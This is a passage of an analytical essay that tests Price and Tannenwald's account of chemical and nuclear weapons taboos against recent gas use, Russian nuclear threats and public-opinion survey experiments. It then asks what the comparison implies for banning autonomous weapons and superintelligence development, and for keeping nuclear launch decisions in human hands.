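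The war in Ukraine is closer to Price and Tannenwald's subject. OPCW experts visited three times at Ukraine's request and confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas. Police may use it, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. Ukraine had counted more than 12,500 incidents involving Russian chemical munitions by March 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. That month, the OPCW said allegations against both sides were still growing. It has not said who was responsible, because its standing mandate to do so covers only Syria.

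Price and Tannenwald did not count the American use of CS tear gas in Vietnam as evidence against the taboo. The law has become stricter since then, so some of what is now a violation would once have counted as restraint. Still, the use of tear gas tests the boundary between chemical and ordinary weapons, and Price thinks the taboo consists largely of that boundary.

A more basic problem with his test is that if restraint and violation followed by denial both show that the norm is strong, it is hard to see what could count against it. Kowert and Legro's complaint also applies here. The test becomes useful if we define failure in advance: a government defends gas as a legitimate weapon, other governments don't object, and more armies adopt it. No government in these cases has defended gas as Germany did in the First World War. But some violators have faced little punishment, and Sudan's government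 has been accused since Syria's was. The taboo on using gas openly looks fairly secure, but the taboo on using it and denying it looks weaker than Price thought in 2013.

### Russian nuclear threats

Nobody has broken the nuclear taboo in this way, so the recent evidence consists mostly of threats. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Putin has used nuclear threats to discourage American and European support for Ukraine. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) list these threats and the modernization of nuclear arsenals among the reasons to ask how much longer non-use can last.

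The wording of the threats matters on Price's test. Putin spoke of protecting "the existence of the Russian state, our sovereignty and independence". The reference to the state's existence resembles the exception the World Court left open in 1996. A leader who regarded nuclear weapons as ordinary munitions would not need such a grave reason. But a threat is useful only if others believe Russia might carry it out, so Putin gains by making the taboo look weak. Fear of how nuclear-armed Western states might respond would also explain Russia's restraint. The threats therefore do little to settle whether deterrence or the taboo explains the non-use of nuclear weapons.

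### How firmly the public rejects nuclear weapons

In survey experiments, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. Much of this work builds on *Atomic Aversion* (2013), in which Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on al-Qaeda. They found only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and few signs that people considered them unthinkable. Attitudes depended largely on whether a nuclear strike would work better than a conventional one.

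Sagan and Valentino reported in 2017 that most Americans would back a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if they believed it would save 20,000 American soldiers. With Janina Dill, they later found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the American experiment with added questions about law and ethics, and found that norms against attacking civilians significantly constrained opinion. In other surveys, support for using nuclear weapons fell when people learned more about the drawbacks.

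*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), based on experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, also found that people who oppose nuclear weapons become more accepting of them as the projected deaths of American troops rise. This resembles Dolan's account of General Marshall, in which a protected value gives way when it conflicts with another.

These results suggest that the American public has no taboo in the strict sense of rejecting nuclear weapons without weighing the consequences, but it may still have moral objections to using them. Goddard and Larkin distinguish the belief that nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves from the belief that killing civilians is wrong. Someone who opposes a nuclear strike because it would kill civilians is following a norm against killing civilians, which is not specific to nuclear weapons.

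### Two experiments with opposite rankings

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023), in *The lesser evil?*, compared nuclear and chemical weapons directly. They told 2,350 Americans and Britons that a coalition led by their two countries was fighting North Korea and suffering heavy losses. Each person then read that the commander had proposed one type of strike, either conventional, nuclear or chemical, to force a surrender. Among the 2,138 who passed the attention checks, 43 percent approved of the conventional strike, 21 percent of the nuclear one and 14 percent of the chemical one. Changing the number of expected civilian deaths made no significant difference.

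People expected the nuclear strike to kill more civilians, so overestimating the deadliness of gas does not explain why they rejected it. In a second survey of 596 people, most considered the two weapons equally immoral. But more than twice as many associated gas with "rogue states" as did so with nuclear weapons, and 60 percent linked nuclear weapons more closely with modern, powerful countries, while 6 percent chose gas. These associations closely fit Price's history of gas as the weapon of the "uncivilized." The survey does not prove that they caused the disapproval, because the researchers did not vary them.

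Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, found the opposite ranking. They used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a choice to estimate the effect of each. In the scenario, Japan was in conflict with China and Russia, and the United States was considering strikes on an enemy munitions factory. Each of 1,046 Americans rated twenty strikes, shown in pairs, on a five-point approval scale. The strikes differed in target country, weapon, chance of success and death toll.

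Approval was 0.731 points lower for a chemical weapon than for a conventional one, 0.756 lower for a biological weapon and 0.909 lower for a nuclear weapon. Killing "a massive amount" of people instead of "some" lowered approval by 0.571. Raising the chance of success from 65 to 95 percent raised it by only 0.179.

Allison and colleagues call casualties the main influence on support, and respondents said so too. But their estimates for approval suggest that the weapon could matter more. A conventional strike on a Russian factory with a 65 percent chance of success and "some" deaths scored 2.84. Changing one feature at a time gives:

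conventional strike, "massive" deaths: 2.84 − 0.571 ≈ 2.27

nuclear strike, "some" deaths: 2.84 − 0.909 ≈ 1.93

Respondents were more willing to accept a conventional attack that killed many people than a nuclear strike that killed far fewer. This looks much like a taboo, and it is what we would expect if Price and Tannenwald were right about permissive effects. However, some respondents may not have believed that a nuclear strike would kill so few people.

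The designs differed in several ways that could have reversed the ranking:

| | Smetana and colleagues | Allison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April–May 2021 | January 2023 |
| Enemy | North Korea, after air strikes had eliminated its ability to use nuclear and chemical weapons | China or Russia, both nuclear-armed |
| Target | An army | A factory and the surrounding area |
| Each person judged | One strike | Twenty strikes, in pairs, using six types of weapon |
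| Stated deaths | No figure, or a range between 25,000 and 160,000 | "Some", "many" or "a massive amount" |

The enemy's ability to retaliate is probably the most important difference. Allison and colleagues play it down because respondents thought a counterattack was about equally likely after a conventional strike (87.1 percent) and a chemical one (87.6 percent). But they did not ask how severe respondents expected the counterattack to be, and severity is what someone afraid of nuclear war would care about.

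People may also judge the weapons differently when they see them side by side. A person who reads only about gas may react to its associations with terrorists and outlaws, while someone choosing between gas and a nuclear bomb is more likely to compare their effects. Smetana and colleagues' second survey, which asked for direct comparisons, offers slight support for this. Most people saw no difference, but those who did more often thought nuclear use would be the worse breach of international law and set the more dangerous precedent.

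The wording of the death tolls could have contributed. In Allison and colleagues' results, nuclear strikes scored about 0.28 points below chemical ones when "some" people died, but only 0.11 below when a "massive" number did. Respondents may have imagined extra deaths from a nuclear weapon when the stated toll was vague and low. Yet Smetana and colleagues found the same level of approval when they gave no figure, which counts against this explanation. Russia's threats between the two surveys may also have made nuclear weapons more frightening. Only an experiment that changed these features one at a time could separate their effects.

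The two experiments' results differ less than their opposite rankings suggest. In the North Korean scenario, the gap between conventional and nuclear strikes was 22 percentage points, while the gap between nuclear and chemical strikes was only 7. Allison and colleagues put the difference between nuclear and chemical strikes at 0.14 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. In both experiments, people distinguished sharply between these weapons and conventional ones, but much less between chemical and nuclear weapons.

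In 1996 Price and Tannenwald judged the nuclear taboo probably stronger than the chemical one. The record of use since then is consistent with that judgment, but gas is also easier to make and to use in secret, and using it carries less risk of catastrophe. The surveys do not show that the public abhors nuclear weapons more than chemical weapons, which lends some support to the deterrence theorist's view that the bomb's destructive power explains the difference in use.

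### From public opinion to the decisions of leaders

Public surveys are relevant to the argument because Price and Tannenwald thought that leaders such as Eisenhower and Dulles held back partly for fear of a public backlash. Allison and colleagues cite evidence that British politicians change their views when they see polling, and that military officers grow wary of recommending force when the public opposes it. In their summary for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, they argue that norms make certain weapons politically harder to use, since leaders must defend their choice to a sceptical audience.

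Survey answers may still be a poor guide to the backlash a leader would face. The experiments begin after a commander has proposed the strike or while the military is considering it, whereas a strong taboo would keep anyone from proposing it. Approval may also change once the public sees the victims, and some people who profess the norm may not hold it deeply. In *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (2022), Christopher Blair, Jonathan Chu and Joshua Schwartz distinguish sincere from insincere opponents of gas.

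Leaders may also think differently from the public. Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* reports substantial gaps between the two groups for both weapons. Reid Pauly's study of Cold War war games, which Goddard and Larkin discuss, looks at people closer to those who decide whether to use such weapons. He found that the players worried about both retaliation and appearing to be warmongers.

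The choice of countries also limits the evidence. The United States and Britain have given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, which may be one reason their citizens associate gas with outlaws and nuclear weapons with great powers. Neither experiment sampled people in Syria, North Korea or Russia, the states accused of most of the recent chemical attacks. Public disapproval may have less influence on leaders in those countries anyway.

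## What the comparison implies for new weapons and for AI

Price and Tannenwald make only modest claims about how prohibitions on weapons form, describing their aims as "more descriptive than theoretical". But their two histories show that the process varies. Law can come early, as it did for gas, or late, as it did for the bomb. A prohibition can start in one country and spread abroad, or start in agreements between governments. Power politics, moral revulsion and domestic politics can each produce one, by design or by accident. A norm can even grow while governments act against it, as the nuclear taboo did while the United States built its war plans around the bomb.

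A list this open rules out very little. It does count against the common rationalist view that norms come mainly from negotiators setting up institutions, because nobody negotiated the nuclear taboo.

Governments banned gas shells before anyone had developed modern chemical weapons. In their boldest causal claim, Price and Tannenwald call this timing "perhaps the single most outstanding feature" behind the success of the ban. If they are right, people who fear a new technology should try to ban it before anyone develops it.

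### What an early ban needs

The Hague conference of 1899 offers a good test because the delegates prohibited other weapons as well as gas. The political scientist Robert Trager notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) that they also banned dropping bombs from balloons and using bullets that expand in the body.

The ban on bombing from balloons came as early as the gas ban, four years before the Wright brothers flew, and it also covered similar new methods of bombing. But it ran for only five years, because an American delegate, William Crozier, argued that air attacks might one day become accurate enough to shorten wars. Governments renewed it in 1907, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign. Italian airmen bombed Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and by the 1940s air forces were burning down cities.

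The gas ban also failed in its first big war, but it had no expiry date, and after 1918 diplomats could present new agreements as a return to an old rule. Usefulness probably mattered as well, since soldiers valued gas but could fight without it, whereas by 1918 no general would have given up aircraft, which armies also needed for reconnaissance. A country that kept aircraft for other purposes could start bombing with them at short notice.

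Expanding bullets make the timing claim look even weaker. British troops already had them when the conference met, so the ban was not early, yet armies have largely obeyed it when fighting each other. Ordinary bullets are nearly as effective. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco, who studies the law of war, writes that many colonial powers read the ban as covering only wars between European nations, much as they did with gas.

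The most encouraging modern case is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular weapons. The protocol forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently. Governments agreed to it before any army had come to rely on such lasers, and they have not become a standard weapon since. But armies gave up little, because they kept their lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and dazzling people temporarily. A rationalist can fairly object that few generals wanted the banned weapon.

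An early ban therefore seems to need the main military powers as members, no expiry date, and wording that still fits when the technology changes. Germany released its first chlorine from cylinders, which the ban on gas shells did not clearly cover. Armies also need another way to do the weapon's job. The delegates of 1899 accepted the gas ban because they did not expect it to matter, an advantage that is hard to reproduce on purpose.

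Trager thinks the later treaties on chemical and biological weapons were relatively easy for a similar reason. Some powerful countries considered these weapons less effective than others they had, so they worried less about cheating. Trabucco goes further and says attempts to ban a weapon usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. The nuclear taboo is a partial exception, since it forbids using the weapons but not having them.

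### What writers on AI have taken from these cases

Several scholars have looked to nuclear or chemical weapons for lessons about AI, but none of the four discussed here uses Price and Tannenwald's chapter. Trager cites Richard Hanania's later article on the nuclear taboo. Trabucco refers to a "legal taboo" on chemical weapons without mentioning the chapter.

Eoin McNamara, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, comes closest to Price and Tannenwald's subject in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), which cites Tannenwald's 2005 article. He suggests that a global treaty could stigmatize governments that seek an advantage from especially dangerous kinds of AI. He doubts stigma would be enough, because AI is easier to copy than nuclear weapons, and he would add licences and the tracking of computer chips. He also expects governments to struggle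 to agree on which dangers to address first, and suggests starting with narrower military uses.

McNamara uses "nuclear taboo" for the shame attached to acquiring nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement that limits who may have them. Price and Tannenwald mean a norm against using them. The distinction matters for AI because the norm against acquisition is younger, depends more on inspections, and applies unequally, since five countries may keep their weapons and the rest may not acquire any.

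Trager recommends an unequal arrangement of this kind for autonomous weapons. A few powerful states would keep the technology, help stop its spread, and give security guarantees to states that went without it. He argues that arms control does not happen when it would limit the power of powerful states. This may be realistic, but Price and Tannenwald's account of the Arab states' complaints about Israel's nuclear arsenal suggests that the excluded countries would object.

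Most AI governance research that draws on nuclear history concerns institutions, strategy and verification. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, and her reference list includes nothing by Price or Tannenwald. Many of the works are about whether AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and how anyone could check compliance with an agreement about software. Some propose controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium and plutonium, since chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and a trained model that is leaked or released can spread without them.

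In these works, norms appear largely as a fallback for when inspection is too difficult. The 1996 chapter suggests that this undervalues them. Neither the Geneva Protocol nor the nuclear taboo has had inspectors to enforce it. But outsiders could usually detect violations of both norms, and it is much less clear that this would be true of AI.

Hatz defends the comparison against critics who say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. She points out that writers also use nuclear history to borrow concepts, learn from failures, and make radical proposals easier to discuss. One of the failures is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead and rejected it. A government can learn from that episode even if AI has little in common with nuclear weapons.

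### Weapons that select human targets

Some features recur in Price and Tannenwald's histories, though they don't offer a checklist. The weapon belongs to a clear category, its use is visible, a rule against it appears early, its use carries moral weight, states see their identity as at stake, and substitutes are available. Weapons that select and attack people without a human decision have only some of these features.

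Trabucco notes that governments have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and autonomy comes in degrees. A software update can make a drone stop waiting for an operator's approval. A norm could still set a sharp limit somewhere along this range, as the nuclear taboo did when it came to cover even the smallest nuclear bombs. A rule against letting machines choose *people* as targets would be clearer than a rule against autonomy in general.

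The use of an autonomous weapon is harder to detect than a gas attack. Gas causes distinctive injuries and leaves residues that inspectors can sample. A person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone, and the attacker holds the records that would show whether anyone approved the strike. Trager adds that it may be difficult to tell who sent the weapon. Price's test, which depends on how people react to a violation, is hard to apply if nobody can establish that one took place.

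The use of autonomous weapons is still at a fairly early stage. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few places, but not widely. Diplomats have been slow, though. When Trager wrote, eight years of talks under the CCW had just ended in an agreement to meet for ten more days.

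The latest round of UN talks on AI weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which the talks are held, has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International, reports that on the last night Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding.

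In 1899, the Hague delegates accepted a ban on a weapon they hardly thought about. Today's diplomats spend a night arguing over a verb because their governments expect these weapons to matter. Even if this rule comes early in the life of the weapon, it may be too late for governments to accept it out of indifference.

Many people find it abhorrent for a machine to decide to kill someone, and the UN Secretary-General, the Pope and the Red Cross have all called for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Defenders of these weapons argue that they might hit fewer bystanders. Germany and Senator Reed also defended gas on humanitarian grounds, and it took decades for that defence to become unacceptable. But the claim about bystanders could turn out to be true, and the moral objection would then have to rest on a machine making the decision to kill rather than on the harm it does.

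Identity is also at stake to some extent. Trager mentions an American military directive that promises broad human command over autonomous systems, which suggests that the United States wants others to see it as a country that keeps people in charge. But it has not accepted a binding rule, whereas in the 1920s it led the campaign against gas.

Remotely piloted drones can substitute for autonomous ones as long as operators can communicate with their drones. When jamming breaks that connection, a drone that doesn't need it has a large advantage. Autonomous drones therefore resemble aircraft more than gas, which is the main reason to doubt that a general ban would survive a major war.

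A norm against machines choosing people as targets still seems possible. Some observers want governments to write a treaty outside the CCW so that no single country could veto it. Tannenwald's later work supports this idea to some extent, since states without nuclear weapons helped to stigmatize them despite American opposition. The drawback is that countries with the weapons may not join such a treaty, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty banning them.

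### A ban on building superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports developing it. Like the ban on gas shells, this ban would come before the technology exists, but most of the other features look less favorable.

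AI is hard to place in a forbidden category because it is a general-purpose technology. A nuclear explosion is a distinct event, and people came to reject even useful ones. Price and Tannenwald cite Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, on a 1970s proposal to generate electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in caverns. Experts dismissed it without argument. People seem unlikely to reject AI this way when it helps them at work or finds new drugs. A ban would have to separate permitted from forbidden work within a single line of research, perhaps by computing power or test results, and developers would have reasons to dispute any boundary.

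Training a model also produces no visible signal like the flash or cloud of a nuclear explosion. Outsiders can see large data centres, but not necessarily what runs in them. The government or company training a model may not know in advance how capable it will be, and so could exceed a capability limit without meaning to.

With AI, the feared act may be development rather than use, which is the deepest difference from the earlier cases. The nuclear and chemical taboos that Price and Tannenwald described in 1996 left states free to have the weapons. The norm against gas recovered from violations, and the nuclear taboo followed two bombings. If people who fear losing control of a superintelligent system are right, a single violation could be fatal, and others might have no chance to condemn it and strengthen the rule. Trager's point that bans can be useful even when someone breaks them would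 then offer little reassurance. It would still apply to some extent if the danger grew gradually, because a ban that slowed most developers would give people more time.

The stigma would also have to affect different people. American presidents controlled the bomb, so a taboo could work by influencing a few officials. Advanced AI is built by private firms that compete for customers and investors. A norm may still be possible, because companies fear a public backlash, as Eisenhower and Dulles did, and employees can refuse to do the work. Trager notes that biologists took the lead in regulating gene editing, starting with a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975.

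AI companies disagree about what a responsible developer should do. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A company that considers itself the safest competitor can also treat that as a reason to keep building.

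An AI taboo would have to draw its moral force from an imagined disaster. This is conceivable, since Price and Tannenwald suggest that taboos carry images of "implicit possible futures", but people in 1946 could look at photographs of Hiroshima. Hatz reports that several authors see the lack of any comparable agreement about AI's dangers as a major obstacle. As substitutes, narrower AI systems could provide many of the benefits, but they would not reassure a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage.

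Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that relies on deterrence. The threat of attacks on AI facilities would discourage any country from trying to dominate through superintelligence. A deterrence theorist could expect this to work without any stigma. Price and Tannenwald would ask how some training runs come to count as provocations and others as ordinary business. Rivals would need some shared understanding of the difference before they could make the threat clear.

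Diplomats have not come close to a ban. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, states that no country, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the call was too weak.

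Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and hold the companies to account, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people came to trust because governments held their makers to account. This is a model of safe production, which is quite different from a taboo that marks some act as one nobody should commit.

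### Leaving nuclear launch decisions to machines

In the same speech, Guterres said that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with human beings alone. Such a rule looks more like a taboo. The category is fairly clear, the rule would come early, and the horror of nuclear war already gives it moral force. Governments also have an obvious substitute, which is to keep people in charge. Trager wrote in 2022 that most nuclear experts found handing launch decisions to machines anathema, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of those decisions.

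Even here, outsiders could not easily see a violation. Trager points to an existing Russian "doomsday" system, which many people think stays off most of the time. He also warns that faster missiles could push governments toward automation by leaving leaders less time to decide.
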